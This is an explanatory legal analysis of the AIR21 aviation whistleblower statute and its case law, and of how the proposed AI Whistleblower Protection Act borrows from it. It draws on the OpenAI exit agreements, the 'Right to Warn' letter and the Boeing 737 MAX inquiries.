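# AIR21 as a model for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies

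## What is AIR21, and why is it proposed as a model for AI?

AIR21 is the short name for Section 519, the whistleblower section of the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* (2000), a United States aviation law. The section, now 49 U.S.C. 42121, forbids airlines and their contractors from firing or otherwise punishing workers for reporting safety violations. The main bill in Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies borrows its complaint procedure. Such laws are needed because American workers have little protection without them.

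### Dismissal at will and its exceptions

In every state except Montana, an employer can dismiss a worker without notice or reason unless a contract provides otherwise. Lawyers call this employment at will. *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026), a law journal note on health and safety whistleblowers, describes how legislatures and courts have created exceptions to it since the middle of the twentieth century. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred employers from dismissing people because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Later statutes added age, disability and, in some settings, whistleblowing. Courts in many states also let workers sue over a dismissal that violates a clear public policy of the state, for example when a worker is fired for refusing to commit perjury.

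Judges have often read that last exception narrowly. Most state whistleblower statutes, according to Ali, protect only workers who report illegal conduct or conduct they reasonably believe to be illegal. Catherine Coward had worked for eight years as a psychiatric nurse at MCG Health in Georgia when a patient attempted suicide. She told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made the attempt possible, and MCG fired her. Her claim under Georgia's whistleblower statute failed because no Georgia law made understaffing a crime, and the court treated staffing as internal policy. Georgia does not recognize the public policy claim either, so she had no other legal recourse. A few states, including New York, also protect workers who warn of serious danger to the public.

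A typical whistleblower law uses a rule-based test, which requires the report to concern an actual or alleged breach of a law, regulation or standard. New York adds a danger-based test, under which a report of serious danger can qualify even if no one has broken a rule. Much of the debate over AI whistleblowers is about which test to use.

Congress has not passed a general whistleblower law for private employers. It has legislated one industry at a time, often after something went wrong. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws covering nuclear energy in 1978, federal employees in 1989, airlines in 2000, and Wall Street in 2010. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service reviewed forty federal whistleblower and anti-retaliation laws, eleven of them enacted after 1999, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Survey of Federal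 Whistleblower Laws, and More from CRS*. A worker's whistleblower rights therefore depend heavily on the industry, and workers in a new industry may have none.

### The parts of a whistleblower law

These statutes differ considerably in detail, but each must specify who is protected, what they may report, to whom, how they prove a claim, and what they get if they win. AIR21 is a convenient example because its original text covers all of these in a few pages.

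AIR21 originally protected employees of airlines and of the contractors and subcontractors that do safety-sensitive work for them, and Congress later added employees of aircraft manufacturers. Other whistleblower laws cover different groups, and some include job applicants, interns and volunteers. AIR21 uses a rule-based test for what a worker may report. The report must concern "any violation or alleged violation" of a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order, regulation or standard, or of another federal law on airline safety. The worker may report to the employer or the federal government, but the text does not mention journalists or the public. A report that meets the conditions on both content and recipient is a protected disclosure, and an employer who punishes someone for making it commits retaliation.

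Some state statutes require workers to report to a supervisor first, and others require them to report to the government first. A worker without a lawyer can therefore lose protection for an otherwise protected report by taking it to the wrong one.

Retaliation is hard to prove because employers rarely say they are firing someone for speaking up. Suppose a mechanic reports a skipped inspection and the airline dismisses him a month later, citing lateness. Under AIR21 he has to show that the report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision, even if lateness did too. The airline can still win, but only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway, which is a heavier burden than the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the U.S. House of Representatives' whistleblower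 office, points out that some federal laws are less favorable to the worker.

A worker who wins under AIR21 gets the job back, with back pay, compensation for other losses and, on request, legal costs. Workers have 90 days to file a complaint. Deadlines elsewhere in federal law range from 30 days, under the general workplace safety statute, to three years for federal employees. The House office also lists a law for intelligence staff that prohibits retaliation but gives victims no way to seek relief.

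### Why Congress passed AIR21

Airline workers gained protection late under this patchwork of laws. Representative James Oberstar introduced a bill to protect them in 1987 after Mary Mitten, a pilot for the regional airline Comair, testified to Congress about maintenance surveillance at her company. After her testimony, a vice president called her in and told her her actions had been inappropriate. The House passed a bill in 1988, but the Senate never took it up.

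Oberstar retold the story, along with a worse one, at the 1996 hearing recorded in the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *H.R. 3187, Aviation Safety Protection Act* (1996). Eastern Airlines had kept an aircraft flying after a hard landing. A flight attendant thought something was wrong, but company officials would not listen. She and a mechanic called ahead to the next stop, where an inspection found a seven-foot crease in the fuselage. The FAA grounded the plane in Chicago because of a call to its hotline, and Eastern dismissed the mechanic within days.

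John Duncan, who chaired the 1996 hearing, noted that more than a dozen federal laws already protected workers who disclosed health or safety problems, including nuclear plant workers, miners, truckers and farm laborers. Apparently none covered airline employees. The hearing took place two months after the crash of ValuJet Flight 592, but the bill's sponsor, James Clyburn, pointed out that he had introduced it before the accident. Susan Clayton, who led the flight attendants' union at ValuJet, told the members that federal law protected her union work but not her safety reports.

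Another ValuJet flight attendant, Mimi Halperin, brought a letter, signed by most of her colleagues, that called Clayton's public statements about the airline reckless. Clayton replied that many had signed out of fear for their jobs. Both women supported the bill, as did ValuJet. Nobody at the hearing gave a count of how often airlines punished people for reporting, and Oberstar himself called such cases rare, but he argued that a rare dismissal frightens many other workers into silence. Patricia Friend, the union's international president, added that the FAA could not put an inspector on every aircraft, whereas flight attendants, pilots and mechanics were already there.

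Clyburn expected airlines to object that they had every reason to prevent crashes without a new law. He answered that an airline doing what it should would not notice the law. The bill took four more years to pass. In March 1999 Senators John Kerry and Charles Grassley introduced a Senate version. The Office of Senator Kerry's *Kerry, Grassley Introduce Bi-partisan Whistleblower Protection Legislation* (1999) said it would close a "loophole" in workplace safety law that left out aviation employees. Congress added the protection to that year's bill to renew the FAA's funding and powers, which became law on April 5, 2000. A quarter of a century later, Grassley is also the lead sponsor of the AI bill.

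The Department of Labor and the FAA divide the work on AIR21 complaints. The Labor Department handles retaliation through its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Under OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Discrimination Complaints under Section 519* (2002), a case can go from OSHA's investigators to a Labor Department judge, then to a review board and finally to a federal appeals court. OSHA must tell the FAA about each complaint, and the FAA may submit its views as the case goes on. According to the FAA's *AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program* page, the FAA investigates the alleged safety violation and leaves the employment dispute to OSHA. The people deciding whether a mechanic lost his job unfairly therefore do not have to decide whether the aircraft was safe. This division is sensible as long as there is an expert regulator to investigate safety.

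### AI workers and the "Right to Warn"

AI workers are now in roughly the same legal position as airline workers were in 1996. Technology employees have no federal whistleblower statute of their own, as the House whistleblower office acknowledges, so federal law protects them only if their report fits a statute written for something else. Staff at publicly traded companies may have a claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, but only if they report securities or shareholder fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, as Bloomberg Government explains in *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Some states have begun to pass their own protections, including California, whose 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, covers certain warnings of catastrophic risk.

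The issue became public in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign exit agreements with very broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the non-disparagement term, a promise not to criticize the company, would have run indefinitely and barred even criticism based on publicly known facts.

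Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement. He had nearly $2 million in equity at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Quartz reported that he had left after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for a much more capable future form of AI. Press coverage led OpenAI to apologize and promise not to enforce the terms, but the law that allowed it to propose them did not change. Bullock and Arnold think a court might well refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even when the lawsuit would fail.

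On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). By TIME's count, eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Friend had made a similar argument to Congress about flight attendants, but she was offering help to a regulator that already existed.

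The signers put four requests, and they put them to the companies, not to Congress:

- an end to agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to reprisals against a critic's vested equity;
- an anonymous channel to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization;
- freedom to raise concerns openly, the public included, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

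The last of these goes well beyond AIR21, which has never protected disclosures to the public. Hilton and colleagues accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one exists, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public otherwise.

Their central complaint was that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while no regulation yet covered many of the dangers that worried them. Airline workers in the 1990s, by contrast, could usually point to a rule their employer had broken. At the 1996 hearing, for instance, Representative Peter DeFazio spoke of pilots whose employers made them fly sick, in breach of FAA rules. An AI researcher who thinks a model is dangerous often has no such rule to cite, and so is more like Coward, the Georgia nurse, than the Eastern mechanic.

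Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical case. A company's own tests show that its new model will, with some coaxing, plan devastating cyberattacks. The company is racing its competitors, so it adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. An employee reports this in confidence to a government agency, and the company fires her. After a disaster, a creative prosecutor might find a crime in the company's conduct, but Bullock and Arnold doubt that the employee would have any legal recourse before one.

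The same exit agreements also raised concerns in securities, an area that did have rules. In 2024 whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, alleging that OpenAI's agreements failed to exempt reports of securities violations and required prior approval for disclosures to federal authorities. Luskin describes the letter, a copy of which reached Grassley's office, and adds that OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. These whistleblowers had an agency and a body of law to turn to, but someone worried about what a model might do to the public did not.

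### What the AI bill borrows

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the Senate on May 15, 2025, as S. 1792, with five co-sponsors from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced the House companion, H.R. 3460, the same day. The sponsors' stated reason was that restrictive severance and nondisclosure terms in exit agreements discourage staff from making disclosures to the federal government (Office of Senator Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

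Under Section 3 of the bill, complaints to the Secretary of Labor would follow the "rules and procedures set forth in section 42121(b) of title 49," which is AIR21's whistleblower provision, and the same burdens of proof would apply. A dismissed AI researcher would therefore file with the same department as a dismissed aviation mechanic, and would also have to show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. Congress would not have to invent a procedure, and the Labor Department would use one it has run since the early 2000s.

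The AI bill takes its procedure from subsection (b) of AIR21 but does not use subsection (a), which sets out what a worker may report. Section 2 of the bill instead defines an "AI violation". Like AIR21, the definition includes breaches of federal law, but it also includes any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. That phrase comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees.

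## Which reports does AIR21 protect, and must a rule have been broken?

Subsection (a) of AIR21 sets out which employers it covers, what they may not do and which reports it protects. Its core dates from 2000, but the U.S. Congress has since widened "air carrier safety" to "aviation safety".

### Employers and workers

AIR21 applies to airlines, which hold FAA operating certificates under section 44705 of title 49, and to companies that design or build aircraft, which hold FAA certificates under section 44704. It also applies to their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Subsection (e) defines a contractor as a company that does safety-sensitive work for an airline or commercial operator, or on the design or production of an aircraft or its parts. The FAA gives repair stations as an example, so a mechanic at an independent repair shop has the same rights as one employed by an airline.

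AIR21 did not cover manufacturers until 2020, after the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The Labor Department's regulation, OSHA's *Purpose and scope* (2002), still refers only to air carriers and their contractors and subcontractors. Before the change, a worker at the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier complained that the company had fired him for reporting safety problems on an aircraft that had been flight-tested in Wichita, Kansas. According to the Department of Labor's digest of AIR21 decisions, OSHA dismissed his complaint because Bombardier was not an air carrier and he was not an employee under the law. A Labor Department judge let the case continue, a federal court refused Bombardier's request to stop it, and the case settled in 2016.

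AIR21's protection also depends on where the employee works. In *Shi v. Moog* (2019), a worker in China complained about counterfeit parts in aircraft that were built and flown in the United States. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals from the department's judges, dismissed his retaliation claim because AIR21 does not apply abroad. The Board held that the key question is where the employee has his permanent or principal worksite, so his claim would have failed even if the company had made the decision to retaliate in the United States. The FAA had investigated the matter, so his warning had reached the safety regulator even though he had no claim.

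In 2013, before the Board decided *Shi*, a judge let an American maintenance technician stationed at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris pursue a claim against Delta. The technician said his supervisor had falsified FAA safety clearance documents. The judge reasoned that AIR21 is not chiefly a labor law and that its purpose is to encourage airline employees to speak up about safety violations. In *Shi*, the Board accepted that the law's wider purpose may be safety but thought its whistleblower provision focuses on the employment relationship. The Board outranks the judges, so a technician in Paris would probably now lose. AI companies with researchers in London or Zurich could face the same dispute over workers abroad under a law worded like AIR21.

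Subsection (d) removes protection from a worker who deliberately causes a safety violation without direction from the employer. A mechanic who skips a repair on his own initiative and then reports it cannot use AIR21 to keep his job, but he can if his supervisor told him to skip it. A mechanic who makes an honest mistake also keeps his protection, because the exclusion covers only deliberate violations. The exclusion mentions employees of certificate holders, contractors and subcontractors, but not employees of suppliers.

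### What counts as retaliation

An employer may not discharge a worker for a protected report or "otherwise discriminate" in pay, terms, conditions or privileges of employment. OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry* gives a broad range of examples, including demotion, reduced hours, threats, isolating or mocking an employee, and falsely accusing one of poor performance. According to the law firm Zuckerman Law, the Board decided in *Williams v. American Airlines* (2010) that written and verbal reprimands count, as do counseling sessions if the employer mentions possible discipline. Paid leave can sometimes qualify too.

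Retaliation can follow workers to their next job. Since 1996, airlines have had to share former pilots' records with prospective employers, so that a dangerous pilot cannot move to an airline that does not know the history. In *Hirst v. Southeast Airlines* (2004), a Labor Department judge pointed out that this also lets a manager ruin an honest pilot's career with one entry, and described AIR21 as a counterbalance. Zuckerman Law gives the example of a worker whose reports of safety problems at Pegasus Elite Aviation, a private aviation company in California, led to an inspection. OSHA found that Pegasus then sent a falsified, negative record to the worker's new employer, which fired the worker. In 2022 the Labor Department ordered Pegasus to pay $958,000.

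AIR21 can also protect aviation workers from retaliatory lawsuits. One airline that sued nine whistleblowers for defamation was ordered to withdraw the suit and pay them $7.9 million.

### The employer, the government and the press

AIR21 protects workers whether they report first to their employer or to the government. It also protects workers who have not yet reported, if the employer knows they are about to. It covers workers who have someone else report for them, and workers who file, testify or help in a proceeding about a violation. According to OSHA, an employer also may not punish a worker for refusing an assignment that the worker reasonably believes would break an aviation safety rule. Subsection (a) does not mention refusals, but they are common in the cases because pilots often raise a safety problem by declining to fly.

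The text does not mention Congress, but it probably covers reports to Congress, which is part of the federal government. The law's history supports this reading. Oberstar's first bill followed Mary Mitten's testimony to Congress about maintenance at Comair, and leaving Congress out would fail to protect the kind of witness who prompted the law. An airline could argue that Congress names itself when it wants to be included, as it did in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act two years later. But Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a federal "regulatory or law enforcement agency", which plainly excludes Congress, so its drafters had to add members and committees of Congress separately. AIR21's phrase, "Federal Government", is broader. A cautious worker can avoid the argument by also sending the report to the FAA.

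Reports to the press are much harder to bring under AIR21. The nearest appeals court precedent is *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a Sarbanes-Oxley case about two Boeing auditors who had talked to a newspaper. According to the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the Ninth Circuit held that the law's main clause did not protect contacts with the press, though it left open whether another clause might. That clause, like AIR21, lists who may receive a report, and journalists are not on the list. AIR21 does protect a worker who "caused" information to reach the government, so a mechanic could argue that he meant the FAA to read the article, but relying on that argument would be risky after *Tides*.

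Some other federal laws protect more kinds of disclosure than AIR21 does. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes the case of Gutierrez, a laboratory employee who had spoken publicly about health and safety problems. His employer gave him a smaller raise than others in his group and told him not to discuss such concerns outside "established avenues". OSHA found that this broke a whistleblower law other than AIR21, a judge ordered restitution, and the Administrative Review Board agreed that the disclosure was protected. Some environmental statutes, including the Clean Air Act, protect workers who take part in any action that carries out the purposes of the statute. That wording could cover a disclosure to a newspaper, and AIR21 has no equivalent.

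AIR21 also gives workers no general way to challenge a gag rule. NetJets, a private jet company, had a manual that required pilots to tell management before writing up safety issues, and a policy against recordings relating to its business. In *Hoffman v. NetJets Aviation* (2011), a pilot argued that the reporting rule broke an aviation regulation and that the recording policy was unlawful because it made no exception for protected activity. The Board held that it could decide only whether NetJets had retaliated against him in applying the policies. Because he had not proved retaliation, the Board had no power to declare them invalid. One member dissented and would have struck down the recording policy as written. Under the majority's approach, an AI researcher who objected to a nondisclosure agreement could not get it struck down until her employer had used it against her.

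### The rule-based test

AIR21 requires an actual or alleged violation, but a violation of an FAA "standard" is enough. The FAA's examples of standards include manuals it has accepted or approved, approved training programs, and exemptions it has granted from its own rules. An airline's maintenance manual can therefore count as an FAA standard, although the airline wrote it. These manuals are far more detailed than the regulations and list the individual steps of an inspection, so a mechanic who sees a colleague skip a step can usually cite the page that requires it. An AI developer may also have a detailed safety plan, but no federal agency approves it, so an employee who reports a breach of the plan is not reporting a violation of a federal standard.

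The worker does not have to be right that a rule was broken. In *Furland v. American Airlines* (2011), the Administrative Review Board confirmed that the worker need not prove an actual violation. The statute covers an "alleged" violation and does not mention belief, but the Board requires a reasonable belief. Under *Sewade v. Halo-Flight* (2015), AIR21 protects information related to a violation or alleged violation if the employee's belief in the violation is "subjectively and objectively reasonable". The worker must actually have believed that a rule was broken, and a similar person in the same position could have believed it too. The Board applied the same test in *Bondurant v. Southwest Airlines* (2016) and *Burdette v. ExpressJet Airlines* (2016).

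An airline cannot win just by showing that nothing was wrong with its aircraft. It can win if the worker knew nothing was wrong and complained to make trouble, or if nobody with the worker's training would have suspected a violation. AIR21 protects workers more than the FAA's guidance page suggests, because the page omits the word "alleged" from its list of protected acts. A mechanic who read only that page might think she had to be certain before reporting a violation.

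The worker also does not have to cite the rule. In *Newell v. Airgas* (2018), a trucking case, the Board held that an employee need not have expressed the belief in a violation when making the complaint. The Board can also consider what the worker had said before. In a December 2024 case in the Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions*, a pilot had entered mechanical defects in an aircraft's logbook. The entries themselves described only the aircraft, but he had already complained to management, including by email, that other pilots were failing to record defects. FAA rules require pilots to record mechanical irregularities they learn of. The Board found that his entries effectively reported violations by the pilots who had flown the aircraft before him.

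Much of the aviation workforce has a legal duty to report problems, which makes the rule-based test easier to satisfy. When a rule requires someone to record a problem, failing to record it breaks the rule, even if the problem turns out to be harmless. Continental Airlines suspended Roger Luder, a pilot, for logging turbulence that an aircraft had encountered on an earlier flight. The Administrative Review Board found that this was retaliation, and Continental appealed to the Fifth Circuit. In *Continental Airlines, Incorporated v. Administrative Review Board* (2016), the court described AIR21 as a law meant to encourage reports of FAA violations.

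### Broad rules that widen the test

Some FAA rules are so general that a concern about danger is almost automatically a concern about a violation. The most important of these in the cases is 14 CFR 91.3, which makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. Pilots must also make sure the aircraft is airworthy, and they cannot delegate that duty.

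The pilot in *Hirst* learned that the maximum gross weight of the aircraft he was due to fly had gone up from 105,000 to 108,000 pounds. He called the dispatcher to question it and was referred to a captain, who assured him that the increase was correct and complied with FAA regulations. Hirst asked for written documentation by fax. The captain told him to fly, he refused, and the captain told him to come to the company's offices the next day and hand in his manuals and identification. Southeast Airlines denied firing him, but the judge found that it had, and that it had violated AIR21. Hirst did not have to show that the aircraft was too heavy. As the pilot, he was personally responsible for the flight, and a verbal assurance did not relieve him of that responsibility.

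*Douglas v. SkyWest* goes further by protecting a report of a danger that had not yet arisen. Douglas, also a pilot, reported that his crew would be unfit to make a 4:00 a.m. flight. SkyWest argued that AIR21 does not protect predictions of future unfitness. According to The Employment Law Group, another whistleblower law firm, the judge rejected this argument because federal regulations give the pilot in command final authority and responsibility. The Board affirmed. It found substantial evidence that Douglas genuinely believed flying would violate air safety regulations, and that this belief was reasonable given how fatigue affects safety.

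Douglas was making a forecast, as AI researchers do when they warn that a model might help someone plan an attack. His forecast met a rule-based test because the rules make pilots responsible for judging whether a flight will be safe. So for pilots, AIR21 can come close to a danger-based test, although the statute does not contain one. No federal rule gives anyone at an AI company similar personal responsibility for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

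A rule can also widen the test by incorporating other rules. Under 14 CFR 91.703(a), aircraft flying abroad must follow the flight rules of the country they are in, and over the high seas they must follow international rules. One pilot's case concerned missing letters of authorization, the FAA documents that permit an operator to make particular kinds of flight. A judge decided that his belief in a violation was neither held in good faith nor objectively reasonable. The Board reversed that finding in June 2024, according to the Department of Labor's summary. A rule like 91.703(a) gives workers many more possible violations to cite but makes it harder for them to know whether one has happened, so the reasonable belief standard is particularly useful in such cases.

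14 CFR 91.13, probably the FAA's broadest operating rule, forbids operating an aircraft in a careless or reckless way that endangers other people or their property. An airline can break the rule as well as a pilot, because the FAA's definition of "operate" includes authorizing a flight. A worker might try to fit almost any serious danger in the air under the rule. But because it concerns the operation of aircraft, a complaint that a particular plane should not take off fits it much better than a complaint about a training budget or a staffing plan.

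### A safety worry with no rule behind it

Even broad rules do not cover every complaint. The employment law firm FordHarrison reported on *Seuring v. Delta*, in which the worker's claim concerned maintenance on a foreign military aircraft. After a trial, the judge dismissed the case on three grounds, one of which was that Seuring had not engaged in protected activity because he lacked an objectively reasonable belief that anyone had violated a federal aviation regulation. Under this test, he could have been right that the work was poor and still lost if no FAA rule applied to it.

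The Board therefore asks whether the employee believed there was a violation. A sincere and well-founded belief that something is dangerous is not enough. In most aviation disputes nobody notices the difference, because the FAA has regulated the subject in detail and a dangerous practice is usually also prohibited. But where the rules are lenient or out of date, a practice can be dangerous and still be allowed.

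For example, 14 CFR 121.377 requires an airline to give each maintenance worker at least 24 consecutive hours off in any seven days, or the equivalent within a calendar month. Under the monthly option, the airline can group the rest days together, so a long run of consecutive shifts can be legal.

Suppose a mechanic sees that a colleague has signed off a landing gear inspection without doing one of its steps. She tells her supervisor, and the airline stops giving her overtime. She has a good claim. The step was in a manual that the FAA had accepted, which makes it a standard. Telling her supervisor counts as telling her employer, and OSHA lists denial of overtime as retaliation. She does not have to show that the landing gear was unsafe. She would be protected even if the colleague had done the step, as long as she had good reason to think it was skipped.

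A month later she tells the same supervisor that the night schedule, with twelve-hour shifts and six nights in a row, is exhausting the crew and will eventually cause an accident. She knows that the schedule complies with 121.377. This time the airline fires her. AIR21 gives her no claim, because she has not reported a violation and does not believe there has been one, even though the danger may well be greater than that of one missed step on one aircraft. She is in much the same position as Catherine Coward, the Georgia nurse who complained of understaffing.

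Her case would be stronger if she could connect the schedule to a rule. She might have reported that exhausted colleagues were missing required steps, or found that the airline's own manual set a stricter limit on hours. She might also argue that the airline was ignoring a hazard it had to assess under its safety management system, the formal program for controlling risk that the FAA requires. A pilot with the same complaint about a particular flight could rely on 91.3, as Douglas did.

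She might have had a stronger case if she had miscounted her rest days and concluded that the schedule was illegal. She could then argue that she had reported an alleged violation, and the case would depend on whether a trained mechanic could reasonably have made that mistake. Because she read the rule correctly, she can't make that argument.

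## What did the 737 MAX show about dangers that broke no specific rule?

The Boeing 737 MAX raised the same problem in real life as the hypothetical case of the exhausted mechanic. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the aircraft's certification had complied with FAA regulations.

### How MCAS contributed to the crashes

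The MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, was the latest version of an airliner dating from the 1960s. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

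The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes two crashes in which MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. On October 29, 2018, it did so more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff. The same fault had appeared on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized it and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it. On March 10, 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

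Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave the software more power over the stabilizer at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign approval with the request to the FAA.

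### What the inquiries found on compliance

Peter DeFazio, who had spoken about sick pilots at the 1996 hearing, chaired the committee by the time of the crashes. After an 18-month investigation, its Democratic staff concluded in their final report that if "a compliant airplane suffered from two deadly crashes in less than five months", the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The staff accepted Boeing's and the FAA's claim that the MAX was compliant for the sake of argument, without confirming it themselves.

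After the Lion Air crash, the FAA office that oversees Boeing began reviewing how it had approved MCAS. A draft dated February 8, 2019 stated that the review "did not reveal any noncompliance". It noted some assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted, but listed them as opportunities for improvement that needed no corrective action. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came a month later, and the FAA never finished the review. The agency refused to give the committee a copy of the draft but let committee staff read it remotely.

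The draft shows how weak a worker's position could have been. If an engineer had warned in February 2019 that MCAS was dangerous and claimed that it broke a rule, the FAA's own specialists would have disagreed with him about the rule. The draft does not prove that MCAS met every rule, though. Its reviewers found that some of Boeing's evidence of compliance was in emails and internal papers that the certification plans did not point to, and the committee doubted that the FAA had fully understood the system.

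Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to a failure like an unexpected MCAS activation within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to one in a simulator, and he judged the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called it inexcusable that Boeing kept this from its customers and the FAA, but acknowledged that no rule had required Boeing to share it.

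Four of the people who knew about the test were authorized representatives, Boeing employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee documented lapses by representatives but wrote that "not all of these instances violated FAA regulations or guidance".

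The FAA had also expressly allowed one of the MAX's weaknesses. Since 1982, newly designed airliners have commonly had a crew alerting system, which shows pilots what has failed and helps them decide what to deal with first. Boeing argued that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive, and the FAA granted an exception. The committee thought such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes. A Boeing worker who objected to leaving it out could not have called the omission a violation, because the FAA had approved it.

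A warning about MCAS itself might have done better under a rule-based test. The FAA's design rules for large aircraft, at 14 CFR 25.1309, required that any failure that would prevent a safe landing be extremely improbable. In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. If Boeing had punished him, he could have said that he suspected a breach of 25.1309, and under the reasonable belief standard he would not have needed the FAA to agree. But the rule would have been much less use to someone who accepted that the aircraft complied with it and thought the rule itself was too lax.

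### Where Boeing broke rules or hid information

Other parts of the story did involve broken rules. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert was part of the design the FAA had approved, so Boeing had to deliver aircraft with a working alert, according to Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head. The alert did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after it found out. An employee who reported this would easily have met a test that required a broken rule. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure complained that, as of September 2020, the FAA had still not held Boeing accountable.

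Boeing also tried to keep MCAS from attracting attention. In June 2013 its employees agreed to describe the software as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A colleague who reported that deception would have been reporting a federal crime.

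MCAS also violated Boeing's own design requirements, including one that it not interfere with recovery from a dive. Because those requirements were internal, breaking them did not necessarily violate an FAA standard. Whether a company's own safety commitments should count as rules also matters in the state AI laws.

### Curtis Ewbank and synthetic airspeed

Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, wanted the MAX to have synthetic airspeed, a feature already on Boeing's 787. An aircraft normally calculates its speed from air pressure measured through small tubes on the nose. Synthetic airspeed is an independent estimate from other data, including satellite positioning, the angle of attack and the last known wind. Pilots can use it if the normal reading fails. Because the calculation uses the angle of attack, it can also help reveal a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

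An internal Boeing paper of March 2014 recommended adding synthetic airspeed to the 737, including the MAX, at the next suitable software update. It was one of eight changes meant to prevent accidents in which pilots lose control. Boeing did not make the change. According to Ewbank's complaint, as reported by HeraldNet, managers twice rejected the idea because of its cost and its possible effect on pilot training, and Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, rejected it a third time for the same reasons. Boeing was determined to let pilots of the older 737 fly the MAX without simulator sessions, and a technical pilot had warned in 2013 that synthetic airspeed could put that at risk.

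Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, told the committee he had not known about the proposal. He said Boeing sometimes turned down changes because of schedule, cost or "functionality that wasn't required".

Ewbank resigned in 2015 and rejoined Boeing in 2018, according to AirInsight's *MAX Whistleblower Identifies Additional Issues with MAX* (2020). After the second crash he filed an internal ethics complaint, in which he wrote that management cared more about cost and schedule than about safety or quality, and that "the fear of retaliation is high, despite all official assurances". CNN's *Boeing engineer filed complaint alleging culture of profit over safety* (2019) reported that Boeing sent the complaint to the Justice Department. The FBI interviewed him, and in June 2020 he wrote to the Senate committee that oversees aviation.

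The feature may not have saved either aircraft. Ewbank was unsure in his complaint, according to Plant's *Reports say Boeing insider filed safety complaint about Max*, although in his letter to the Senate he thought it might have. The House committee thought it could have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew diagnosed the problem correctly without the feature and still could not recover.

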